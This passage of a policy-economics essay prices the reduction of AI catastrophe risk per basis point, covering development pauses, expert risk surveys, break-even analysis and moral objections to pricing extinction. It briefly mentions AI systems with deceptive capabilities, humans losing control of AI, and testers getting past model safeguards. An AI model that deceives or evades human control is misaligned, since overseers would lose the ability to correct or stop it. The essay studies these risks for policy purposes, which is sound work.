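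Another condition concerns the risk from inventing technologies, rather than from living with them. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments faster doesn't change the total risk. But if doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly risk, perhaps because nobody has time to check the results, doing them faster raises the total. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may then be finite, though it stays above zero as long as existing technology is dangerous.

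Suppose the total risk from invention doubles when the pace doubles. If it is 2% at today's pace, the total risk, including 2% from existing technology, is 4%. Doubling or halving the pace raises the total to 5%, so today's pace is best. But if invention carries a 10% risk at today's pace, the total is 12%, and halving the pace lowers it to 9%. Someone who thinks developing advanced AI is the greatest danger humanity faces can therefore accept the whole model and still want to slow down.

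Delaying AI alone also differs from slowing growth in general, because work on vaccines or safety research can continue. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the paper, a commenter raised an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that growth helps unsafe AI projects more than safe ones, because the work of building an unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people.

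### The price implied by a 60-to-90-day wait

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a delay whose cost can be estimated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation of models. An agency could lengthen the period. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because of its benefits. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

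Customers could still use the new model during the wait, so the cost comes from the later arrival of the models that follow. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The table assumes a four-month delay and safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year, the rate Bostrom calls moderate. Four months of safety work would remove 3.5 basis points from a 1% risk, or 35 from a 10% risk. The last two rows use Jones's model with γ = 2 and convert the harm into dollars at $340 billion per basis point.

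| What the delayed AI would bring | Cost of a four-month delay | Implied price per basis point if the risk is 1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output worth 1% of GDP a year | $100 billion | $30 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% growth | $2.2 trillion | $640 billion | $64 billion |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | $7.4 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $210 billion |

A government that adopted the rule would show that it was willing to pay at least the price in the cell whose assumptions it accepted. At Jones's price, the wait is worthwhile in every case except the two in which AI transforms the economy and has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If safety work removed half the risk each year, every price in the table would be about a sixth as high, and the wait would be worthwhile in one of those two cases and almost break even in the other.

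The top row is probably too low for AI that can do most office work. The bottom row assumes that growth jumps and deaths halve as soon as the AI arrives, but drug trials alone would delay the fall in deaths. The implied price therefore probably lies between these extremes, though it depends on a guess about the rate of safety progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

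Gan's own model covers a much longer slowdown and gives a much lower price per basis point. An AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path, reaching every milestone some months late. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, development needs a smaller share of it, and the rest goes to more safety research. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the chance of humans permanently losing control of AI falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. If AI services are worth 1% of GDP a year, the slowdown costs about $200 billion and removes 6,700 basis points of risk, or about $30 million per basis point. The price is this low mainly because Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75%, which leaves so much risk to remove. Gan reports the loss to customers and the risk but does not convert one into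 the other.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version of the wait. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout would delay the same milestone by about four weeks. Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models separate the present from the dangerous one, a generous assumption made in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

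The price per basis point supports part of this criticism. If each extra week costs about the same and reduces risk by about the same amount, a 90-day wait has nearly the same price per basis point as a 14-day one, so anyone who thinks the shorter wait is worthwhile should want the longer one. This no longer holds when safety work has diminishing returns or a rival is about to take the lead.

The length of a delay is also a poor guide to its benefit. Anthropic recently postponed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland puts the postponement at six weeks and estimates that it sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Such a delay gives safety researchers very little extra time, so its cost per basis point could be far higher than that of a waiting period.

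## Whether the reduction in risk can be measured

A ministry that will pay $5 billion per basis point of risk removed needs to know how many basis points a measure removes. A health service gets the equivalent figure from trials, in which researchers randomly assign half the patients to a drug and half to the existing treatment, then compare how long and how well each group lives. They can then estimate the drug's average benefit, say two QALYs, and how far off that estimate might be.

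Nobody can run such a trial for an AI catastrophe. Even if we could run it on many worlds, distinguishing a 1.49% risk from a 1.5% risk would take about 23 million worlds with the safety measure and 23 million without it, by the usual formula for planning trials. A drug trial couldn't detect so small an effect either, but most drugs worth paying for have much larger effects.

Drug researchers also know what can go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) gives the example of liver damage, a common side effect. Doctors can recognise it and know what it does to patients, so a regulator mostly needs to learn how often a particular drug causes it. Medicine took over a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make such counting possible, whereas the numbers available so far for AI catastrophes are opinions.

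### What experts have estimated

The largest set of opinions comes from a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. The second probability should be lower than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, but it was twice as high.

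In the same survey, wording had a bigger effect on forecasts of automation. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked the similar-sounding question of when machines could fully take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

The 2022 forecasting tournament was meant to improve on one-off surveys by having participants discuss the questions for months and giving them incentives to persuade each other, but their forecasts hardly converged. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

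The organisers also tested wording on the general public. College graduates who gave a percentage put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%. Others first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Specialists are surely less suggestible, but they have no experience of extinction either.

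For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more, assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Its 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the real risk could lie well outside it.

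"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. This threshold is much lower than Shulman and Thornley's 5 billion deaths, and its parts are far from equal. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. Reducing the risk by one basis point is therefore worth $1 billion if the event is a million deaths, but $10 million if it is a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels might not match across types of harm, that experts may have pictured whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold.

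The 24 figures can't be combined into a total risk either, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks, so experts may have counted the same disaster several times. If the risks were independent, 18 of them with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years.

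### From the size of a risk to the effect of a measure

These studies mostly estimate how large the risk is, while a ministry that has set a price on risk reduction needs to know how much a measure would change it. The Delphi study comes closest to estimating this, because the experts also rated each risk assuming that organisations and governments adopt pragmatic safety measures. Under that assumption, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. Competition between AI developers or states fell from 16.6% to below 10%. Every risk stayed above 5%, so in the experts' judgement the measures would reduce this one by between 660 and 1,160 basis points.

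The value of the estimated reduction in risk depends on which catastrophe the experts had in mind. It is worth between $6.6 billion and $11.6 billion if they meant $100 billion in losses, and between $660 billion and $1.16 trillion if they meant a million deaths. The experts also judged the measures as a package, so their answers don't show which measures account for the reduction.

Asking experts about individual measures has produced less. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked 24 US experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures in early 2025. The experts were not optimistic that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical with each round of assessment.

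A model can calculate an exact reduction in risk, but only by assuming how safety work affects risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a lab that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly at the start. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the analyst assumes a 75% risk at full speed, and from 25% to 14% if the analyst assumes 25%. The estimated reduction is therefore 2,400 or 1,100 basis points, depending on the assumed starting risk. The comparison between policies depends less on that assumption. In both cases, the policy comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows the lab's research on more capable models.

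Blocking one route to catastrophe may also reduce total risk by less than it reduces the risk from that route. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break a catastrophe into steps, from the initial failure through its spread to the failure of any recovery, and ask what could interrupt each one. They decline to estimate a probability of extinction. They argue that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from that route, but that nobody should claim a fall in overall risk without examining the other routes. Suppose a rule limiting access to biological design tools would halve a 20-basis-point misuse risk if nobody it stopped found another way to do the same harm. If two-fifths of them did, the rule would reduce the risk by six basis points instead of ten.

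### Catastrophes that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* is mainly about another problem with adding up the known routes, which is that nobody can give an event a probability until someone has thought of it. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past events counts only the first group. They call this the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

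Their remedy borrows from terrorism insurance. Since 2016 the US Treasury has run an annual exercise in which, as Carpenter describes it, officials write one detailed attack scenario and insurers estimate what it would cost them. One recent scenario had a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind direction and the affected neighbourhoods specified. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose a continuing cycle:

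1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Professional underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates of events that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an updated figure for that kind of risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle repeats.

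In one of their sample stories, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 people. These details help an underwriter estimate the damage, since ridership and medical costs are known. The probability is much harder to estimate. In the Treasury's terrorism exercise, insurers mainly report losses, so an AI version would need them to supply probabilities that the Treasury's version largely does without.

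The total from such an exercise starts too low and rises as people think of more scenarios. If underwriters put three scenarios at 10, 5 and 3 basis points over a decade, the total is 18 basis points. Adding a fourth at 6 raises it to 24, though the actual risk has not changed. The exercise can also lower the estimate, because some frightening scenarios look much less likely once someone writes down each step.

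For a ministry, the most useful of Carpenter and colleagues' requirements is that the stories include points at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. An underwriter could then estimate the probability of the disaster with and without a particular safeguard, and the difference is the risk reduction needed to set a price. The estimate would still be a judgement, but about a specific chain of events that other people can inspect. The method suits a subway attack better than extinction, which no insurer has experience of underwriting.

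### Working backwards from the cost

A ministry without a reliable estimate of the reduction in risk can still use break-even analysis, which starts from the cost. Two RAND studies apply it to AI. *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, October 2025) explores, in RAND's description, what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. The second study, from March 2026, examines whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), it varies the assumptions about risks, benefits and costs instead of relying on a single forecast.

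The table shows what a hypothetical $10 billion programme would have to achieve against disasters of different sizes. It values a death at $10 million, except in the fourth row, which uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious price. The last two rows count only American lives.

| Disaster | What the programme must achieve to break even |
|---|---|
| Accidents costing $1 billion each | Prevent ten of them |
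| One disaster costing $100 billion | Cut its probability by 10 percentage points (1,000 basis points) |
| One disaster killing a million people | Cut its probability by 10 basis points |
| Global catastrophe killing 5 in 9 people | Cut its probability by 0.15 of a basis point |
| Human extinction | Cut its probability by 0.03 of a basis point, or 1 in 340,000 |

The rows are alternatives, so a programme that helps with several of them can do less on each and still pay for itself. Someone who thinks AI extinction is a fantasy might still support the programme because of the first row. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a regular feature of the economy. He and Frelinger built scenarios from past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well short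 of a national catastrophe. Jackson argues that enough of these accidents could cancel much of the benefit of using AI. A ten-year, $10 billion programme would pay for itself by preventing one $1 billion accident a year.

Break-even analysis requires judging only whether an intervention is likely to reduce the risk by at least a given amount. People can often judge this even when they can't estimate the size of the reduction. The method is less helpful near the bottom of the table, because hardly anyone can reliably tell whether a research programme would cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 340,000 or by 1 in 34 million.

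Past research budgets offer little guidance. Governments have funded ordinary science for generations, but economists still struggle to work out what would have happened without the money. *Research Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists this among the problems that current methods can only partly solve. An AI safety programme is even harder to assess, because its benefit would be a disaster that doesn't happen, which nobody can observe.

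### An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100

Suppose analysts can say only that a measure would remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk. At the ministry's price of $5 billion per basis point, the reduction is worth between $500 million and $50 billion. Whether that range is useful depends on what the measure costs.

| Cost of the measure | Reduction needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
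| $200 million | 0.04 basis points | Buy: even the lowest estimate is enough |
| $2 billion | 0.4 basis points | Depends on the estimate, but probably buy |
| $10 billion | 2 basis points | Depends on the estimate, and very close |
| $80 billion | 16 basis points | Refuse: even the highest estimate is too low |

The price is enough to decide the top and bottom rows despite the huge uncertainty. For the two middle rows, the ministry can use the average of the possible reductions. If the reduction is between 0.1 and 10 basis points, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale (so that 0.1 to 1 is as likely as 1 to 10), the average is about 2.1 basis points, worth $10.7 billion. The $10 billion measure then narrowly passes, although it has only about a one-in-three chance of achieving the two-basis-point reduction needed to justify its cost.

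This average depends mostly on the top of the range. If the analysts had chosen 30 basis points as the top instead of 10, which nobody could have shown to be unreasonable, the average would be about 5.2 basis points and the ministry could justify spending $26 billion.

A better estimate is worth more when the decision is close. If the ministry could learn the true reduction in risk before buying the $10 billion measure, it would go ahead only if the reduction was at least two basis points. Its expected gain would rise from about $0.7 billion to $5.2 billion, so a study that revealed the true reduction would be worth up to about $4.4 billion. No study could do so completely, but the potential gain is large enough to justify some expensive attempts. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) similarly say that disagreement among experts should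 prompt policymakers to look for ways to produce evidence faster.

An office with a fixed budget can sometimes rank measures without agreeing on the size of the risk. Suppose two measures cost the same and address the same risk, but one would remove a tenth of it and the other a twentieth. The first is better whether the risk is one basis point or a thousand, although the office still has to trust the estimates of a tenth and a twentieth. If the measures address different risks, such as misuse and loss of control, the ranking also depends on the relative size of those risks.

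The calculations also depend on the assumed price per basis point, and published prices differ by far more than a factor of 100. At $27 million per basis point, the average reduction of 2.1 basis points would be worth only about $58 million, so the ministry should refuse even the $200 million measure.

### Measures that raise the risk

An estimate of between 0.1 and 10 basis points assumes that the measure helps, but safety measures can also do harm. A pause could move development to less careful countries, as Bostrom warned, and a test that misses the real danger could make a company confident enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

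Even a small chance of harm can rule out an expensive measure. If the measure in the last example might instead raise the risk by the same amounts, the $10 billion version is no longer worth buying once the chance that it backfires exceeds about 3.5%. The $200 million version remains worthwhile until that chance reaches about 49%. At even odds, the expected reduction is zero, so the measure isn't worth buying however little it costs.

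People who disagree about AI may also disagree about which measures would backfire. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will probably resemble earlier technologies, with similar downsides, such as inequality. On that view, drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse. The paper instead recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. Someone who expects superintelligence soon might estimate that the same drastic measures would reduce risk by many basis points. Averaging the two opinions would hide a disagreement that evidence might resolve.

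Supporters of slowing AI down have similar doubts. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on the blog Noahpinion, favours preparing to pace the automation of AI research, but its writers are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if serious and irreversible harm turns out to be unlikely, and that target only activities that could cause such harm. This is a reasonable way to choose when it is unclear whether a measure would help or do harm. But it would exclude many of the measures that could remove the most risk if the danger is real, so a ministry that used it for every decision would be betting heavily that the danger is small.

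### Estimates that money depends on

Once a ministry publishes a price of $5 billion per basis point of risk reduction, anyone who wants $10 billion for a safety project knows they have to claim a reduction of at least two basis points. Drug companies are also tempted to exaggerate their products' benefits, but they have to produce trial results. An AI safety team could offer a model, a survey of sympathetic experts or its own judgement, and a reviewer who thought the true reduction was one basis point would have trouble proving it.

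An AI company seeking permission to release a model has the opposite interest, because a low estimate of the added risk makes the release easier to justify. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) contrast AI with nuclear power, where the first formal risk analyses established thresholds that society came to accept. They argue that AI developers have taken over decisions about how much risk is tolerable, and that these decisions need democratic deliberation. The Delphi experts gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks, but judged users and the public the most vulnerable to them.

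Honest estimates can also lead the ministry to overpay, because it funds the projects with the highest estimates, and those are more likely to be too high. Suppose 20 projects cost $8 billion each and would each remove one basis point of risk. At $5 billion per basis point, none is worth funding. The analysts' estimates are off by a factor of three, too high for half the projects and too low for the other half. The ministry funds the ten projects with the high estimates, spending $80 billion to remove an expected 30 basis points, and removes only ten. A ministry that knew how large its analysts' errors usually were could reduce the high estimates before applying the price, but it would need a record of past errors, which extinction estimates don't produce.

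Keeping the people who make the estimates separate from those who benefit from them would help reduce deliberate exaggeration. Carpenter and colleagues find value in keeping scenario writers independent of underwriters, partly to improve the estimates. Insurers that bear some of the losses have a further reason to be careful, because they lose money if they underestimate a disaster. This incentive works for a $100 billion accident but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

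A ministry could also pay for results that it can check. Sienicki and Sienicki look for intermediate quantities that researchers can measure. Plausible examples would be how often testers can get past a model's safeguards, or how long operators take to notice and stop an AI system that is doing something it shouldn't. An auditor can verify that this time has fallen from an hour to a minute. Converting that reduction into basis points of risk would still be guesswork, but the ministry could do the conversion itself, publish it and apply the same one to every applicant.

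## Objections to putting a price on extinction

Suppose the ministry publishes its price of $5 billion per basis point of risk removed, and an AI company then offers the treasury $5 billion for permission to release a model that would add one basis point of extinction risk. One basis point is more than 800,000 expected deaths, so the company is offering about $6,000 for each.

Almost everyone would want the ministry to refuse, and some would add that it invited the offer by naming a price. But a good reason to turn this company away may not be a reason against using the price for its ordinary purpose, deciding what safety measures to buy.

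### The argument from implied prices

Supporters of an explicit price reason in four steps:

1. Every decision about safety trades risk against something else, such as money, time or another risk.
2. Each decision therefore implies a price for risk.
3. When implied prices differ from one decision to the next, governments waste chances to reduce risk.
4. Stating one price makes decisions consistent and lets outsiders challenge them.

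Safety involves trade-offs. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that people should pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if that is all it costs, but governments rarely face choices like that. Removing the worst dangers of AI would also mean giving up large gains in income and health.

The claim that each decision implies a price is imprecise, because the price depends on how much risk the decision-makers believed they were removing. If analysts expect a $10 billion measure to remove one basis point of risk but ministers expect it to remove ten, the ministers think they are paying $1 billion per basis point, not $10 billion.

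Kelman objects in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) that the price implied by a decision plays no part in making it. If regulators spend $1 billion on a rule that saves 100 lives, economists say that they "in effect" value a life at $10 million or more. But the regulators may have weighed the lives against the money without a price per life in mind, and may learn the figure only when someone calculates it afterwards.

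Kelman is probably right about how officials think, but the argument for a price doesn't depend on that. If one office buys a one-basis-point reduction in risk for $10 billion while another refuses the same reduction for $2 billion, the government has wasted $8 billion.

Most of the evidence that inconsistency leads to avoidable deaths comes from other fields. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, describe a widely cited study in which the cost of saving a year of life ranged from nothing to $99 billion. A later study estimated that the United States could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by moving money to the cheapest measures. John Graham, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". But Heinzerling and Ackerman, who oppose cost-benefit analysis of environmental rules, point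 out that the government had never proposed any of the pollution controls in their extract from the study, including the $99 billion one. No money was therefore being wasted on those controls.

Some differences in price are also reasonable. A day of skiing, a day of construction work and drinking about 20 litres of water at the old American arsenic limit each carry a risk of death of a little under one in a million. Heinzerling and Ackerman think the government has most reason to protect the water drinkers, who never agreed to the risk, and least reason to protect the skiers. This distinction matters less when a ministry compares two measures against the same AI catastrophe, because both protect the same people from the same event.

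Using the same threshold for every policy saves lives only if money saved on one policy can be spent on another. Cancelling a costly rule on AI companies, for example, gives a public research programme no extra money.

A published price doesn't always make decisions easier to challenge. When the US Environmental Protection Agency analysed its arsenic rule, it had no dollar value for a case of non-fatal bladder cancer, so it used the value for a case of chronic bronchitis, which anyone who saw only the total could not have known. *Distribution and Disputation* (2023) recommends being as open as possible about how values influence such analyses, while leaving political decisions out of them. For the ministry, this means publishing both the $5 billion figure and how it arrived at it.

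The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a government buying several measures against the same risk, with money it could move between them, should pay about the same for each basis point of risk reduction. It doesn't settle what the government should do when a company wants to add a basis point of risk.

### Whether a price for buying is also a price for selling

The company could argue that the ministry is inconsistent, because if removing a basis point of risk is worth $5 billion, then adding one and paying the public $5 billion should leave it no worse off.

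This confuses what a basis point of risk reduction is worth with what it costs. By the ministry's own figures, a basis point is worth $20 billion, and it pays only $5 billion because measures are available at that price. Similarly, NunoSempere wouldn't sell his $500 headphones for $500 unless he could replace them for that amount.

The company can improve its case by proposing that the ministry spend the $5 billion on a measure that removes one basis point of risk. The total risk would stay the same, and the public would get the new model. This is a serious argument for selling, but it requires three things to be true.

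- The ministry must be able to find a measure that it would not have funded anyway. In the earlier example of four projects, a fund that had bought A, B and C would have to pay $10 billion for the next basis point, although its threshold was $3 billion. The company should pay the cost of the next measure, which is usually higher than the cost of the last one.
- A replacement must exist at the price. A government that could raise money freely would already have bought everything that cost less than a basis point was worth to it, so the company's payment could not undo the harm.
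- Both estimates must be right, although the company gains from a low one and the seller of the replacement from a high one. If each is wrong by a factor of three, the release adds three basis points and the replacement removes a third of one. The risk rises by 2.7 basis points, while the ministry's accounts show no change.

Kelman also bases an objection on the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to lose it. Economists can't use either amount to decide whether a homeowner should have a right to a mountain view, because the amount depends on who already has the right. Similarly, if people have a right not to face the risk from an AI company's model, the company must offer what they would accept, but if the company has a right to release the model, the public must pay to stop it. Someone therefore has to decide who holds the right before economists can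 use either amount to price the risk.

A ministry can therefore pay $5 billion to remove a basis point of risk and refuse to sell one for the same amount. But this distinction is harder to maintain when a regulator uses the price to decide which precautions a company must take. Suppose a company's new model adds a basis point of risk, and a precaution costing $6 billion would remove it. At a price of $5 billion, the regulator would not require the precaution, and the company could release the model and add the risk without paying anyone. This would be worse for the public than a sale, in which the treasury would at least receive $5 billion, yet it would probably provoke much less outrage.

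### Values that money may not measure

Some people would refuse any payment for bearing a risk of extinction because they think no sum could be enough. Anderson (1993), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, argues that cost-benefit analysis wrongly treats human life and the environment as mere commodities, and so overlooks their proper place in public life. Heinzerling and Ackerman add that no payment can compensate people for their own deaths, because money is useless to the dead. They also argue that if the value of a life is infinite or can't be measured, then so is a millionth of that value, and economists can't put that millionth at $6.30.

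The argument that any risk of death is infinitely bad has implausible consequences. If a one-in-a-million chance of death were infinitely bad, driving to the shops would be too. A ministry could not choose between releasing a medical AI system and delaying it, because people might die either way and both expected losses would be infinite.

A more careful version of the objection is that life and money have no common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes a weaker sense of this, in which people can say which of two things is better but not by how much, from a stronger sense, in which they can't rank them at all.

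The weaker sense does not rule out a price. A ministry might be sure that removing a basis point of extinction risk is better than keeping $1 billion and worse than keeping $10 trillion. If it can also make this comparison for every sum in between, the sum at which its answer changes is a price, even if nobody has said how much a life is worth.

In the stronger sense, if the ministry can't rank the two when the cost is between $3 billion and $50 billion, any price in that range is partly arbitrary. Aldred considers the similar idea that two things may be only "roughly equal", and concludes that this is too weak a comparison to support cost-benefit analysis. But an arbitrary figure can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 is no more correct than one of 48, but drivers are safer if everyone follows the same limit. A ministry that buys one basis point of risk reduction for $40 billion and turns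 down another for $4 billion may not have misjudged the value of either, but it has removed less risk than it could have.

Heinzerling and Ackerman's stronger objection is to how the price is derived. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed building a ski resort in a nearby wilderness, although they would have skied there if it were built. What people buy is therefore a poor guide to how they would vote. The economist Amartya Sen notes that asking what one person would pay to clean up a large oil spill makes little sense without saying what others will pay, because one person's money isn't enough to clean it up. The same is true of preventing extinction.

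Kelman thinks people may want public decisions to show more respect for life than their private choices do. Someone who drives too fast can sincerely vote for stricter road safety. This undermines prices taken directly from wages, but a legislature could choose a higher figure after debate, using the VSL as one piece of evidence.

Posner and Sunstein (2020) would count the moral objection as a cost too. They argue that people suffer a real loss when others violate their moral values, and that the best way to measure it is to ask what they would pay to prevent it. An analyst could then count the public's disgust at the company's offer as one of the offer's costs. Posner and Sunstein accept that preventing this distress is not the main reason to protect moral values. Kelman had already pointed out that if distress is what makes an act wrong, a lie could become right because the liar felt no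 guilt. By the same reasoning, the company's offer would become more acceptable as the public got used to such offers.

### People who never agreed to the risk

If the treasury shared the $5 billion among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about 60 cents. In Sunstein's example, workers want $900 to accept the same 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Most of the people exposed to the risk would not get the 60 cents, because the money would go to one country's treasury.

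The company might answer that its model will save more lives than it puts at risk. Kelman would reply that a net gain doesn't always justify an act. He imagines a police chief who frames an innocent man for theft. Nobody ever finds out, and the punishment deters enough crime to prevent more suffering than the man endures. Most people still think the chief acted wrongly. The comparison is imperfect, since the people at risk from the model could also benefit from it, while the innocent man gains nothing. But a healthy 20-year-old gains much less from earlier medical treatments than a dying patient does, and could lose far more.

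Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable. One objector among eight billion people could block any release, and a patient who needed the new model's medical advances could object just as reasonably to a delay. Elected governments already accept risks for their citizens, such as those from power stations and air traffic. But a government can speak only for its own people. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so Jones's price of $340 billion leaves out more than 760,000 expected deaths in other countries. Valuing every expected death worldwide at $10 million would raise the price to more than $8 trillion.

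The lack of consent is a problem even when the risk has no price. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which ones to accept. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts made those decisions. AI companies largely decide how much risk to impose on everyone else, and they pay nothing for it. A price set by a legislature would give the public more say than it has now, though people in other countries would still have none.

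### Rich and poor countries

A price based on what people will pay gives less weight to people with less money. Broughel cites estimates of the value of a statistical life that range from about $100,000 in Ethiopia to more than $16 million in Norway. Suppose a company's AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people in the country that hosts it, or 100 expected deaths. At local prices, the risk would cost the company $10 million in Ethiopia and $1.6 billion in Norway. This would give companies a financial incentive to run their most dangerous experiments in Ethiopia.

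An AI company's location makes no difference to who would die if humanity went extinct, but a world price that added up each country's value of a statistical life would still count a Norwegian's death as 160 times as bad as an Ethiopian's.

Sunstein partly answers this objection by pointing out that a uniform value of life helps poor people when others pay for the protection. Under the company's offer, the company pays and everyone bears the risk, so it should face one high price for every life, wherever the person lives. If the Ethiopian government were spending its own budget on AI safety, a much lower price could be right, because it could save many more people by spending the money on clinics.

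### Paying a fee for catastrophe

A company that expects to earn $30 billion from a model will pay $5 billion for permission to release it, and so will its competitors. If ten companies each released three such models a year, over a decade they would add about 3 percentage points to the chance of extinction, even though each had paid the full price and the treasury had collected $1.5 trillion.

Publishing a value for risk doesn't by itself give anyone permission to impose that risk. As Heinzerling and Ackerman note, nobody can buy the right to kill a person for $6.3 million, the value that American regulators were then using for a statistical life. The law can also ignore some people's willingness to pay. Sunstein points out that harassers might pay more for the chance to harass than their victims would pay to stop them, but harassment is still illegal. A government can likewise count the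 cost of precautions to an AI company without treating the company's profits as a reason to let it endanger people.

A fee might still be better than the current situation, in which a company can release a dangerous model without paying for the risk. A company that expects to earn only $3 billion from such a model would drop it if permission cost $5 billion. But the fee would do harm if it replaced a ban that would have stopped more profitable models too.

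Kelman worries that a price could weaken a prohibition even if nobody is allowed to pay it. He compares cost-benefit analysis to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. He argues that declaring something not for sale shows that people value it for its own sake and settles the matter, while pricing it leads them to keep reconsidering. For example, if people were constantly asked how much money they would take for their vote, some would start to think their vote was not worth so much after all.

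His evidence is examples from friendship, love and politics. They are persuasive about those subjects, but he has no measurements of whether officials who put a price on road deaths come to care less about preventing them. Politicians can also call human survival priceless and still spend very little on it. By Chevalier's estimate, American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only $0.75 million per life. There is also not much of a taboo to protect, since AI companies already accept some risk whenever they release a powerful model.

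The ministry could reduce the danger by announcing that it will fund any measure that removes a basis point of risk for $5 billion or less, without claiming that a basis point is worth $5 billion. It would fund the same measures either way, and the company would have less reason to think that anything was for sale.

### Rules that could replace a price

Under a fixed risk limit, the amount the company offers would not matter. The ministry would refuse the release because the total risk is already 1.5% and the cap is 1%. But if the risk were 0.5%, the company could release its model without paying anything, and the limit would give the ministry no reason to buy even a very cheap safety measure.

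A limit also has to cover the total risk from all releases, since a hundred releases at one basis point each would add a percentage point. Limits on each individual's risk would not be enough, because they don't account for everyone dying at once. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people. The company's basis point, spread over ten years, is a tenth of that, so it would be well within the limit.

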